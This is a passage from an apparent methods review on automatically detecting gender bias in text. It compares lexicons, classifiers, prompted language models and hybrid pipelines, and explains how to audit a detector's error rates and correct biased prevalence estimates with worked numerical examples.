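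Prompted models can also help build a training set. Bazaid and Zubiaga used a small Llama model to screen 77,603 comments, then oversampled the 17% it labeled sexist. The annotators never saw the model's predictions. Training a classifier directly on a model's labels would save more money, but the classifier would also learn the model's systematic errors. For example, if the model regularly flags advice about the hijab as sexist, the classifier will learn to do the same, however many labels it is trained on.

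### Whether lexicon or classifier still matters

For a few thousand texts, many researchers can now reasonably try a prompt before they collect training labels. Speed matters more with millions of texts. Majumdar and colleagues measured a median of 13 milliseconds per text for a small fine-tuned RoBERTa and about 550 to 630 milliseconds for prompted models with 70 billion parameters or more. Processing ten million texts one at a time would take RoBERTa a day and a half and the larger models more than two months. Running many texts in parallel shortens both times, but the larger models still need over 40 times as much computing. Matching texts against a word list takes less computing than either.

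Repeatability is a stronger reason to keep the older methods. A lexicon will give the same count for the same text next year if nobody edits the list or the matching program, and a saved classifier keeps its weights. *OLAF* (2025) warns that a company can change a model it runs on its own servers without renaming it. Users also can't switch off the randomness in GPT-5.6's answers, which is why Bazaid and Zubiaga ran every prompt three times.

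An update to the model can ruin a study of change over time. Suppose that 10% of comments are sexist every year and the model finds 90% of them. If it also flags 5% of the other comments, it flags 13.5% of all comments. If an update raises that false alarm rate to 10%, the model flags 18% of all comments, and sexism seems to have grown by a third. The researcher would have to label the old comments again with the new version, or use a downloaded model that stays fixed.

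A downloaded model also helps with privacy, because a hospital that isn't allowed to send patients' notes to an outside company can run it on its own computers, as it could a lexicon or a classifier. On the EXIST tweets, the open model Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.71, about the same as GPT-5.2. But it needs much more expensive hardware than a lexicon, and the small Arabic models did poorly.

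An employer who wants to fix a job advertisement can get only a list of matches from a lexicon, but a prompted model can identify a phrase and suggest a replacement. This is more useful if the phrase actually led to the label. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a prompt that makes the model copy out the relevant wording before answering questions about it, so a person can at least confirm that the words are in the text. The employer can then change the phrase and run the prompt again a few times. If the label stays the same, the model probably identified the wrong phrase or only one of several that mattered.

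## Combining lexicons and classifiers

A hybrid pipeline uses both a lexicon and a trained classifier to detect bias. Combining them makes sense in principle because they fail in different ways. Lexicons ignore context and miss unlisted wording, while classifiers learn shortcuts from their training data. But a pipeline can also inherit both sets of weaknesses, so it should at least be shown to outperform a strong classifier alone. Most published examples don't include that comparison.

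| Role of the lexicon | Comparison in the main published example |
|---|---|
| Selects the texts that people label for training | The same classifier without the search words |
| Filters texts before the classifier scores them | The lexicon alone |
| Supplies words for artificial training sentences | Counting the lexicon's words |
| Provides extra input for the classifier | BERT alone |
| Covers some kinds of bias while the classifier covers others | None (a proposal) |
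| Scores texts that the classifier has sorted into groups | None |
| Comes out of the classifier as a list of influential words | None |

### Choosing which texts people label

Biased texts are rare, so developers often search for likely ones with a list of keywords and have people label only the results. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examined how this affects a classifier, using the sexist, racist and neutral tweets that Waseem and Hovy collected with 17 search terms.

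Many of the tweets in Waseem and Hovy's collection argued about whether women should be football commentators, so the words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In a collection closer to a random sample, they were mostly swear words and slurs. Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were, so at least 13 of every 14 flags were wrong.

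A simplified classifier shows how this happens. Suppose it gives each word the weight

weight = ln (share of biased training texts with the word / share of unbiased training texts with the word)

and adds this to the log-odds that a text is biased. On an ordinary site, "football" might occur in 1% of biased texts and 1% of unbiased ones, so its weight would be ln 1, or zero. If a keyword search brings in many arguments about female commentators, the word might occur in 20% of the biased training texts and still in 1% of the others. Its weight is then ln 20, or 3.0, which multiplies the odds by 20. A text that otherwise had a 5% chance of being biased now gets a 51% chance because it mentions football.

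The classifier also used the search terms as clues. When Wiegand and colleagues removed all 17 terms from the tweets, its macro F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.76. When they instead removed 25 topic words such as "football", it fell to 0.75. Both sets are tiny fractions of the vocabulary, so the original score depended noticeably on how the tweets had been collected. On five other datasets, the classifier scored only between 0.53 and 0.62, probably in part because those datasets cover many kinds of abuse besides sexism and racism.

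Keyword sampling also leaves out biased texts that contain none of the search words. *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a university archive's catalogue entry about a doctor who, as a young married woman with two small children, "found it difficult to keep her medical career going". A reader may object that the entry treats marriage and motherhood as the natural end of a woman's career, but a search for sexist terms would not find it. A classifier trained only on keyword results has no examples like this to learn from.

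A classifier can find bias that its lexicon misses. In Vethman and colleagues' study of Dutch job advertisements, every training sentence contained a lexicon term, yet BERT still found probable discrimination in sentences without one. BERT's pretraining helps it recognize synonyms missing from the lexicon, but probably helps less with a form of bias that the lexicon doesn't cover at all.

A search can use a grammatical pattern instead of topic words. Doughman and Khreich collected examples of the generic "he" and "she" by searching Google for "a" followed by an occupation and a gendered pronoun. They noticed that questions such as "How often does a programmer update his skills?" were usually biased, and used this to find more positive examples. The pattern avoids the football problem, but a classifier trained on the results might treat a question mark as evidence of bias. It would also have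 few examples, if any, of a generic "he" that refers to "everyone" or "the reader".

The usual fix is to add harmless texts containing the misleading words to the training data, as Nozza and colleagues tried with words for women. For "football", these could be random tweets that contain the word. Wiegand and colleagues also suggest limiting the number of texts per author, because two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets. Neither fix adds the biased texts that the keywords missed. To include those, the developer has to label some texts that the search did not select.

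### Filtering texts before the classifier

A lexicon can also select texts when the detector is in use. Only texts that contain a listed word go to the classifier, which decides whether each one is biased. Vethman and colleagues combine their word list and BERT model in this way.

Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 sentences are biased. The lexicon passes 20,000 sentences, including 3,500 (70%) of the biased ones. The classifier flags 85% of biased sentences and 10% of unbiased ones.

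Without the filter, the classifier flags 4,250 biased sentences and 9,500 harmless ones, so its precision is 31%. With the filter, it scores 3,500 biased and 16,500 harmless sentences and flags 2,975 and 1,650 of them. Precision rises to 64%, but recall falls from 85% to 60%, because recall is now the product of the two stages:

recall = 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595

| Method | Sentences flagged | Precision | Recall |
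|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon alone | 20,000 | 18% | 70% |
| Classifier alone | 13,750 | 31% | 85% |
| Lexicon, then classifier | 4,625 | 64% | 60% |
| Classifier alone, stricter cut-off | about 4,770 | 62% | 60% |
| Flag if either one does | 29,125 | 16% | 96% |

A developer could get nearly the same doubling of precision without a lexicon by raising the classifier's cut-off. If the classifier's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread in both groups, a cut-off that gives 60% recall would flag about 1.9% of the harmless sentences, for a precision of 62%. The filter helps only if the lexicon contains information that the classifier lacks, and a classifier trained on thousands of labelled texts has often learned the listed words already.

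The example also favors the filter by assuming that the classifier's false alarm rate stays at 10%. Harmless sentences that pass the lexicon contain gendered or insulting words, which often cause false alarms. Sen and colleagues' BERT classifiers flagged up to 37% of the harmless EXIST texts with gendered words. If the rate among the sentences that pass rose to 40%, precision would return to 31%, and the filter would have reduced recall without improving precision.

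If the developer labels only sentences that passed the lexicon filter, the test hides the loss of recall. The pipeline seems to find 85% of the biased sentences because the test leaves out the 1,500 that the lexicon rejected.

A better reason to filter is to save time. At the speed Majumdar and colleagues measured, a small fine-tuned classifier can process all 100,000 sentences in less than half an hour. A large prompted model that takes 0.6 seconds per sentence would need about 17 hours if it processed them one at a time, and the filter would reduce that to a little over three hours. The filter saves even more time when a person does the second stage. 60% recall may be acceptable for an inspector who needs some clear violations to act on, but a researcher who wants to know how common bias is can't ignore the 40% that are missed.

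Flagging a sentence when either the lexicon or the classifier flags it has the opposite effect. Recall in the example rises to 96%, but 24,350 of the 29,125 flagged sentences are harmless. This rule would suit only a task in which missing a biased sentence is much worse than reading five harmless ones.

### Writing training sentences from a lexicon

A developer with a rated lexicon can avoid labelling texts by putting the lexicon's words into sentences. In *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2022) did this for warmth and competence, the two dimensions on which psychologists often place stereotypes. Warmth covers being sociable, moral and cooperative, and competence covers being capable and agentic, so they roughly match communal and agentic traits. For example, homemakers are typically stereotyped as warm but not competent, and rich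 businesspeople as competent but not warm.

Fraser and colleagues started from 235 adjectives that other researchers had rated as high or low on one of the dimensions. They put each adjective into the sentence "These people are always ___" and converted the sentence into a list of numbers with a version of RoBERTa. The average for the warm sentences minus the average for the cold ones gives a direction:

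warmth direction = average of warm sentences − average of cold sentences

A new sentence's warmth score is its position along this direction. Competence is scored the same way. Kerkhof and Reich's topic models use a similar idea, but they learned from blends of listed words instead of sentences.

In the basic version, each adjective had a rating on only one dimension, and the numbers for warm sentences tended to resemble those for incompetent ones. The researchers therefore wrote sentences with two adjectives, such as "smart and friendly", so that each sentence had a known position on both dimensions. They also reduced each sentence to the ten combinations of numbers most useful for predicting the ratings.

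The table gives accuracy on adjectives held back from training. In the last two rows, the model had to get both dimensions right.

| Test sentence | RoBERTa | Average of the word embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| These people are always friendly | 97.9% | 92.3% |
| These people are never friendly | 95.8% | 7.7% |
| These people are always friendly and smart | 84.4% | 65.3% |
| This group is known for being friendly as well as smart | 78.7% | 61.4% |

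None of the training sentences contained "never", so RoBERTa's ability to handle it came from its earlier training. The lexicon supplied only the meaning of warm and cold. This is the best argument for the method, since a few hundred rated words take much less work to produce than thousands of labelled texts. But accuracy dropped when the sentences became more varied, and even the varied sentences were much simpler than ordinary writing.

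Fraser and colleagues then used sentences that crowdworkers had written to express stereotypes about 22 groups, such as nurses, mothers and engineers. They averaged about 54 sentences per group and checked whether the result fell in the quadrant that earlier surveys predicted, such as high warmth and low competence for mothers. The model matched the predicted quadrant for 82% of the groups, compared with 45% for counting words from a much larger, automatically extended lexicon.

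Those percentages correspond to 18 and 10 groups. The word count did worse than always answering "competent but cold" would have, because the surveys put 12 of the 22 groups (55%) in that quadrant. It wrongly counted "poorly educated" as a sign of competence because of "educated", and "looks like an evil scientist" as a sign of warmth because of "like". About 60% of the sentences had no listed word for warmth, and 63% had none for competence.

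The result is weak evidence of how well the model scores single sentences, because averaging 54 of them removes much of the error. Fraser and colleagues also didn't compare their model with one trained on labelled sentences, so they showed an improvement only over word counting. They present a score for every sentence as an advantage, but the method typically fails by scoring sentences that contain no stereotype. For example, "The nurse arrived at nine" would get a warmth score. The model only places sentences on dimensions such as warmth, so someone else has to decide whether a sentence expresses a stereotype.

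Rules can generate labelled text for other kinds of bias too. Doughman and Khreich made extra examples by changing only the pronouns. They replaced a generic "his" with "his/her" and labelled the new sentence unbiased, or did the reverse and labelled it biased. The labels are reliable and need no manual annotation, but a classifier can learn to predict them from the slash alone. That doesn't help it with the difficult case, which is distinguishing a "his" that refers to any programmer from one that refers to John.

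### Lexicon matches as extra features

A lexicon can add information to labelled texts instead of replacing them. The program looks up each word of a text in the lexicon and gives the classifier the matches along with the text. Training then determines how much weight the classifier gives the matches.

*HurtBERT* (Koufakou, Pamungkas and colleagues, 2020) tested this with HurtLex, a lexicon developed from the linguist Tullio De Mauro's list of hurtful Italian words. Other researchers translated the list semi-automatically into 53 languages. The English version has 6,072 entries in 17 categories, including ethnic slurs, female genitalia, animals and words related to prostitution.

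The researchers built two versions of the combined model. The simpler one counts a tweet's matches in each of the lexicon's 17 categories. The other gives each word 17 numbers showing which categories it belongs to, and passes them in order through a small neural network. Both versions join the result to BERT's summary of the tweet before the final classification. The researchers trained each version and plain BERT five times on each of six datasets and averaged the scores.

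| Macro F1, trained and tested on the same collection | BERT alone | With category counts | With categories for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (sexism and racism) | 0.836 | 0.834 | 0.838 |
| HatEval (hate against women and immigrants) | 0.533 | 0.553 | 0.562 |
| HatEval, tested on misogyny only | 0.598 | 0.638 | 0.633 |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.747 |
| AbuseEval (the OLID tweets, relabelled for abuse) | 0.659 | 0.669 | 0.686 |
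| Davidson (hate speech and offensive tweets) | 0.908 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| Founta (abuse and hate) | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.913 |

The misogyny result is the most relevant to gender bias, and the gain of 0.04 is large enough to be useful. The other gains were small. Scores typically varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.02, so an average of five runs has a standard error of up to about 0.009. The difference of 0.002 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets is therefore too small to distinguish from noise.

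Koufakou and colleagues expected the lexicon to help more when a classifier moves to new data, because an insult keeps its meaning across datasets better than a word like "football" does. They also tested every trained model on all the other datasets, for 48 combinations. The version with categories for each word scored an average of 0.007 above plain BERT. The gain averaged 0.023 for models trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, which accounted for more than half of the total gain, and 0.004 for models trained on the other five datasets.

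This pattern fits what Wiegand and colleagues found. Waseem and Hovy's tweets are full of misleading topic words, so a classifier trained on them can benefit more from a list of actual insults. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that lexicon features are useful when the training data is narrow and add little otherwise.

The features did little to help a classifier whose training data was a poor match for the test data. When trained on Davidson's tweets, 83% of which count as offensive, all versions scored about 0.31 on misogyny. If 42% of the misogyny test tweets are hateful, as in HatEval overall, a program that flagged every tweet would score 0.30.

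It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from the lexicon's content, because the more successful version added a second neural network as well as the word categories. To separate the two effects, one could shuffle HurtLex so that each word gets a random word's categories, then retrain the same network. If the gain remained, it would be due to the extra network. Koufakou and colleagues did not run this control.

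A classifier that uses lexicon matches as input also takes in the lexicon's errors. HurtLex lists "potato" in a category for plants, probably because the Italian word is also vulgar slang, so an English tweet about having potatoes for dinner counts as a match. Training can give the whole category little weight, but if the classifier only receives the number of matches in each category, it can't discount one bad entry in an otherwise useful category.

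Koufakou and Scott (2020) report a larger gain in *Lexicon-Enhancement of Embedding-based Approaches Towards the Detection of Abusive Language*, where methods using semantic lexicons raised macro F1 by at least 4% over their baseline. They studied abusive language in general, so the result is only indirect evidence about gender bias.

Havens and colleagues tried a similar approach on the University of Edinburgh's archive catalogue, where bias is subtler than in most tweets. People had labelled 11,888 descriptions for stereotypes and for omissions, where a description leaves out someone's identity or contribution. One description, for example, mentions a portrait of "Laurencin, Apollinaire, and Picasso and his mistress" without naming the mistress. The researchers asked whether knowing where gendered language occurs would help a classifier find these problems.

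They first trained two other models. One marked gendered pronouns, gendered roles such as "Lady" or "father", and masculine or feminine words used for mixed groups. The other marked occupations and labeled people's names as feminine, masculine or unknown. The labels from both models then became extra features for the classifier for omissions and stereotypes. These features serve as lexicon matches, but they contain more errors than simple word matches would because they are a model's predictions.

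| Features | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.899 | 0.643 | 0.747 |
| Words and gendered-language codes | 0.889 | 0.667 | 0.760 |
| Words, name codes and occupation codes | 0.888 | 0.669 | 0.761 |
| Words and all codes | 0.896 | 0.644 | 0.747 |

Either set of codes alone raised recall by about 2.5 points and lowered precision by about one, but using both together removed the gain. Havens and colleagues call that result surprising, and it is a reason for caution about the two single-set results. The combined version used a name model that took the gendered-language codes as input, which made it worse at recognising feminine names (F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.57). Errors building up along this chain of models may partly explain the lost gain.

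A small gain is unsurprising, because the classifier already had the words themselves as features. A code for "gendered role" mostly helps with rare words. "Governess" may appear too rarely in the training data for the classifier to learn a good weight for it, but the code lets the classifier treat it like "Lady" and "mother".

This study doesn't show whether the codes would help a strong classifier, because the only classifier that used them was a linear model based on word frequencies. Havens and colleagues avoided pretrained models to study the catalogue's biases without importing any from other texts. A model like BERT already represents "governess" as similar to other words for women, so it would probably gain less from the codes.

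### A different method for each kind of bias

Doughman and Khreich propose using a lexicon to detect the forms of gender bias that consist of particular words, and trained classifiers to detect the rest.

| Kind of bias | Example | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|
| Generic "he" or "she" | A nurse should ensure that she gets adequate rest | Classifier |
| Stereotypes | All boys are aggressive | Classifier |
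| Hostile or benevolent sexism | Women are incompetent at work | Classifier |
| Job titles and similar words that mark sex | Chairman, cameraman | Lexicon |
| New coinages | Man-sip, man-bread | Lexicon |
| Metaphors | "Cookie" for an attractive woman | Classifier |
| Old sayings | A proverb about a woman's deadly tongue | Classifier |

A rule can easily find gendered pronouns, since English has only a few, but it can't tell whether a pronoun is generic, so Doughman and Khreich leave that decision to a classifier. A sensible design would use a rule to pick out sentences with an occupation and a pronoun, then a classifier to judge only those sentences.

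Old sayings seem to be in the wrong row. Their wording is nearly fixed, so a list of phrases would find most occurrences and would be much easier to build than a set of labelled examples. Metaphors suit a classifier better, because a word like "cookie" usually means a biscuit or a computer file, and a list would match those uses too.

Building the lexicons also takes more work than the table suggests. To list words like "chairman", Doughman and Khreich started with 86 terms from a United Nations guide and used word embeddings to find 100 similar words for each. They kept those that contained a gendered part such as "man" and had a person check them, which left 145 terms. For newly coined words, they narrowed more than two million entries from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang, to about 500. They kept only entries with at least 100 positive votes, yet "man-sip", one of their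 own examples, has 14. Filtering by popularity therefore removes some of the newest words, which an existing list is most likely to lack.

The method in *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (Bartl and Leavy, 2022) could help keep such a list current. It looks up a noun in three online dictionaries and counts words like "woman" and "man" near the start of the definitions. "Nun" counts as feminine because its definition begins with "a woman". A separate rule handles endings such as "-man", since one dictionary defines "businessman" as "a person engaged in" business. The method was right for 84% of nouns in a sample from Wikipedia, compared with about 60% if every noun were labeled neutral.

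Bartl and Leavy detect gendered words, many of which are not biased. "Nun" is accurate for a nun, and "policewoman" is accurate for a particular officer who is a woman, so a program that flags every gendered noun would be wrong about both. A list of gendered words can narrow the search, but a separate step has to check whether the word refers to one known person or to anyone who might hold the job.

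Dividing the work creates a further problem when someone puts the results back together. Suppose that a separate classifier handles each of the eight subtypes that Doughman and Khreich assign to classifiers, and each flags 5% of harmless sentences. If their errors are independent, the share of harmless sentences with at least one flag is

1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34

A third of harmless sentences would be flagged, although each component looks fairly accurate on its own. To keep the total at 5%, each classifier could flag only about 0.6% of harmless sentences. In practice the errors would overlap and the total would be lower, but the developer still needs to test the whole system on ordinary text. Doughman and Khreich supply lists and labelled sentences for some of the subtypes but don't report a test of the combined detector.

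### Classifying first and counting words second

Researchers can also use a classifier and a lexicon to answer different questions about the same material. In *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues studied a collection of search queries and the documents that people had judged relevant to them. Developers use such collections to train search engines, so a difference in how the documents portray men and women could affect search results.

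In one study, researchers fine-tuned BERT on about 3,700 queries that people had labelled as female, male or neutral. In tests, it labelled 85.6% of queries correctly, compared with about 75% for two methods that ignore context. The researchers then applied it to 51,827 new queries, and it labelled 1,405 as female, 2,222 as male and the rest as neutral. They took 1,405 queries from each group and scored the relevant documents with the LIWC lexicon. Documents for female queries contained more words about anxiety and sadness, while those for male queries had more about anger, power and achievement.

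This order suits detecting unequal description across a collection, because the classifier handles the step where context matters most and the lexicon doesn't have to decide whether a single document is biased. However, mistakes in the first step affect the second more than the classifier's accuracy suggests. BERT labelled about 93% of the new queries neutral. If it had wrongly labelled just 1% of some 48,000 neutral queries female, these would make up about 480 of the 1,405 "female" queries, or a third.

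Such mistakes make real differences look smaller. If the wrongly included queries are like other neutral ones, then

measured difference from neutral = precision × true difference

With a third of the female group mislabelled, the study would measure only two-thirds of the true difference between female and neutral queries. If the mistakes are more common in certain topics, they could also make a difference appear where none exists.

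Bigdeli and colleagues checked the classifier by counting male and female words in the documents. The gendered words were mostly female in documents for female queries, mostly male in those for male queries, and roughly balanced in those for neutral queries. This is some evidence against large errors, but it doesn't measure the classifier's precision. They could have estimated that by labelling a few hundred of the 1,405 "female" queries by hand.

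The word counts are also hard to interpret as bias. If more of the female queries concern pregnancy or illness, the relevant pages will contain more words about anxiety, whoever wrote them. LIWC doesn't distinguish a page that portrays women as anxious from one that describes disease symptoms. Bigdeli and colleagues compare their results with psychological research on actual sex differences, which helps a little, but comparing documents on the same topic would be more direct. They also don't compare the pipeline with either method alone, though a list of gendered words could have sorted the queries and a classifier could have scored the documents for emotion.

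### Getting a lexicon out of a classifier

A trained classifier can also supply the words for a lexicon. For a bag-of-words model, this only requires reading off each word's weight. BERT has no single weight per word, so researchers estimate how much each word contributed to a decision.

In *An Explainable Approach to Understanding Gender Stereotype Text*, Jeyaraj and Delany (2024) combined two estimates of how much each word matters to a model's prediction. The first is attention, the weight the model places on each word when it builds its representation of the text. The second is SHAP, which measures how including a word changes the prediction, averaged over different combinations of the other words.

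Suppose a model gives a text a stereotype probability of 0.5 when the text contains neither "she" nor "bake", 0.6 when it contains either one, and 0.9 when it contains both. Adding "she" raises the probability by 0.1 if "bake" is absent and by 0.3 if it is present. The SHAP value for "she" is the average of these two increases, 0.2. The value for "bake" is also 0.2, and the two values add up to the rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

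Jeyaraj and Delany fine-tuned BERT on three sets of texts, including the articles from Cryan and colleagues, to separate stereotypes from their opposites. The model's average recall over the two classes was between 0.70 and 0.78, compared with 0.50 for guessing. They then took the three most influential words from each text. Adjectives and verbs were more common among these words than in the texts as a whole.

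The way they combined the two estimates is puzzling. The published formula is

influence = attention / SHAP value

so a word gets a higher score when its SHAP value is smaller. If two words both have an attention of 0.2 and their SHAP values are 0.2 and 0.02, their influence scores are 1 and 10. The word that barely changed the prediction ranks first. Multiplying the two numbers would have made more sense, and until someone repeats the analysis that way, the resulting word lists are hard to trust. Attention is also a disputed measure of importance, as Jeyaraj and Delany acknowledge.

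Even a perfect estimate of each word's influence would explain only the classifier's decision, which can be wrong. The classifier wrongly labelled "She is outside doing yard work" a stereotype, and words from mistakes like this can enter the lexicon. A lexicon of single words also loses context. The top three words for "She liked to bake cookies and pies all day" were "she", "liked" and "bake". Together they suggest a stereotype, but separate entries for "she" and "liked" would match many harmless sentences.

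Different ways of extracting words can also produce quite different lexicons. The words that best separated the articles in Cryan and colleagues' collection were mostly nouns, but Jeyaraj and Delany found that nouns in the same collection influenced BERT less than adjectives and verbs did. Both results could be correct, because the words that separate the articles need not be the ones that influence BERT.

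Jeyaraj and Delany didn't test the words they extracted as a detector. A simple test would be to score new labelled texts with the extracted list and compare its AUC with those of BERT and an older lexicon. *Who Gets the Callback?* tested its Lasso-selected words in a similar way. If an extracted list came close to BERT's AUC, an employer could use it as a fast detector that shows every word it matches.

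An extracted list is useful even if it fails that test, because a person can check it for words that don't belong. Samory and colleagues found "rt" and "kat" this way, and a similar check of Waseem and Hovy's tweets revealed "football". The developer can then add harmless examples containing those words and retrain the classifier.

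## Checking a detector before relying on its counts

A detector's published score measures how well it performed on the texts its developers tested it on. Anyone who wants to report how many letters or posts in a new collection are biased needs to have people label a sample of that collection to find out how often the detector errs there. The same applies to lexicons, classifiers, prompted models and hybrid pipelines.

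### Drawing the audit sample

The sample should be random and include texts that the detector did not flag. Labelling only flagged texts gives the precision but not the recall, because the biased texts that the detector missed are all unflagged. The annotators should not see the detector's output, because someone who knows that the detector flagged a text may look for reasons to agree.

The uncertainty in recall depends on how many biased texts the sample contains, rather than on its total size. An approximate 95% interval is

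recall ± 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / n)

where n is the number of biased texts. If a detector finds 80 of 100 biased texts, its recall is 0.80, give or take 0.08. If 5% of the collection is biased, getting those 100 texts means labelling about 2,000.

*Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* shows that even a careful audit can leave a detector's recall uncertain when texts are long. The researchers drew 300 speeches at random from the 6,531 they were studying, and two annotators each spent about 40 hours on them. They found 66 sexist speeches, 28 of which contained hostile sexism. The published rates imply that Claude found 12 of those 28, a recall of 0.43. Wilson's method, which suits small counts better than the formula above, gives a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.61.

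Sampling flagged and unflagged texts at different rates can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a detector flags 13,500 of 100,000 texts. Annotators label 500 flagged texts, of which 148 are biased, and 500 unflagged texts, of which 6 are. Scaled up, this gives about 4,000 biased texts among the flagged and 1,040 among the unflagged, so recall is about 0.79. But the estimate of 1,040 is based on only six biased texts. Wilson's interval for it runs from about 480 to 2,240, which would put recall between 0.64 and 0.89. Any extra labelling should therefore go mostly to the unflagged texts.

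The sample can also favour texts with high scores, as long as every text has some chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that samples risky posts more often and divides each post's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection. Weighting cannot correct for leaving out the lowest-scoring texts entirely.

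A sample of deliberately difficult texts helps find a detector's faults but gives misleading rates. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, audited a program that checks chatbot answers for invented facts. For answers to one kind of prompt, the program's precision was 0.67 in a sample rich in hard cases and 0.96 in a balanced one.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision falls when biased texts are rare, as it did in the estimates for BERT and GPT-5.6. If p is the share of texts that are biased, then

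precision = recall × p / (recall × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

where the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags. With a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, only 30% of flags are right if 5% of the texts are biased.

| Share of texts that are biased | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

The detector is the same in every row, so precision measured on a test set where half the texts are biased is almost useless for predicting precision on an ordinary website. Recall and the false-alarm rate carry over better, though they also change if the new texts are harder to judge.

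### When errors differ between groups

Comparisons between men and women are riskier than single counts, because a detector can make more mistakes on one group's texts. In an invented example, a detector checks 1,000 reference letters about men and 1,000 about women. In each group, 20% of the letters are stereotyped, and the detector's recall is 0.80. Its false-alarm rate is 5% for letters about men and 15% for letters about women, perhaps because it has learned to treat words like "she" as a sign of stereotyping.

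| | Letters about men | Letters about women |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped letters | 200 | 200 |
| Stereotyped letters flagged | 160 | 160 |
| Harmless letters | 800 | 800 |
| Harmless letters flagged | 40 | 120 |
| All letters flagged | 200 (20%) | 280 (28%) |

A researcher who trusted the flags would report that referees stereotype women 40% more often than men, even though there is no difference. Running the detector on more letters would only make the false result look more certain.

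The audit makes it possible to undo the error. The flag rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

flag rate = recall × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For men this is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.20, and for women (0.28 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.20. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade text.

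The correction needs to use each group's own error rates. If the researcher used the average false-alarm rate of 10% for both groups, the corrected shares would be 14% for men and 26% for women, and the false gap would grow from 8 points to 11.

Equal error rates don't leave a comparison intact either. They shrink it:

measured gap = (recall − false-alarm rate) × true gap

With a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 10% for both groups, a true gap of 20 points would look like 14.

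The parliamentary speeches suggest that error rates do differ between groups in practice. Claude flagged sexism in 54% of the speeches against women's representation and 21% of those in favour. Across the whole audit, its recall was about 0.45 and its false-alarm rate about 4%. Correcting the counts with those rates implies that 41% of the speeches in favour were sexist, and about 120% of those against, which is an impossible figure. The recall estimate is rough, but the most likely explanation is that Claude caught a larger share of the sexist speeches among opponents than among supporters.

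*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence, though it concerns texts written by men and women rather than about them. It uses 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a site where people tag each post with their own mood. Lexicons, classifiers and language models all made more errors on men's posts. If a detector misses 20% of women's angry posts and 28% of men's, women will seem 11% angrier (0.80 / 0.72 = 1.11) even if both groups are equally angry. In the study, the false difference between men and women exceeded 10% for nearly half of all combinations of model and mood, and reached 50% for the worst.

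An overall score can hide such differences. Crayton's program had an F1 of 0.92, yet its false-alarm rate ranged from 3% to 33% depending on the prompt used to produce the answers. Those rates rest on only 20 to 38 harmless answers each, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. A second audit, which compared the same questions under different prompts, was more conclusive. The program's labels showed one kind of pressure raising the rate of invented facts by 9.3 points, while the reference labels showed a rise of 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Because the reference labels came from another language model, the study shows that the two disagreed but can't establish which was right.

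In the example with the letters, an auditor would need about 140 harmless letters of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between false-alarm rates of 5% and 15%. Detecting smaller differences takes far more letters. *Hate Speech in the Political Discourse on Social Media* (2022) reports that a classifier labeled about 2% of replies to US politicians as hateful, and that the share was 7.71% higher for women than for men, a difference of only about 0.15 percentage points. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1.15% of harmless replies to women and 1% of those to men, these errors alone would produce nearly the whole gap. Detecting such a small difference in false alarms would take roughly 70,000 harmless replies of each kind.

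When positives are rare, even a single corrected count is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. *Online Misogyny Against Female Candidates in the 2022 Brazilian Elections* (2024) reports that a classifier flagged 2.7% of more than 10 million tweets. Assuming a recall of 0.80, the true share would be 2.2% if the false-alarm rate were 1%, and 0.9% if it were 2%. A false-alarm rate of 2.7% would account for every flag. Dobi and colleagues' rule of thumb is to start correcting once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or 0.27% here. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, warns that when only about one text in a thousand is positive, the corrected count is meaningless unless the false-alarm rate is almost zero. The study therefore applied the correction only within a preselected group of reports where positives were common.

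### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

The correction above uses the audit only to estimate error rates. But a random audit sample also contains direct evidence of how common stereotypes are, and newer methods use both kinds of information. The following table extends the example to 10,000 letters about each gender. People label 200 of the letters about each gender, and the table assumes these match the whole collection exactly.

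| Method | Estimated gap between women and men, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Machine labels, uncorrected | 8 (6.8 to 9.2) |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0 (−9.4 to 9.4) |
| The 400 human labels alone | 0 (−7.8 to 7.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 (−6.8 to 6.8) |

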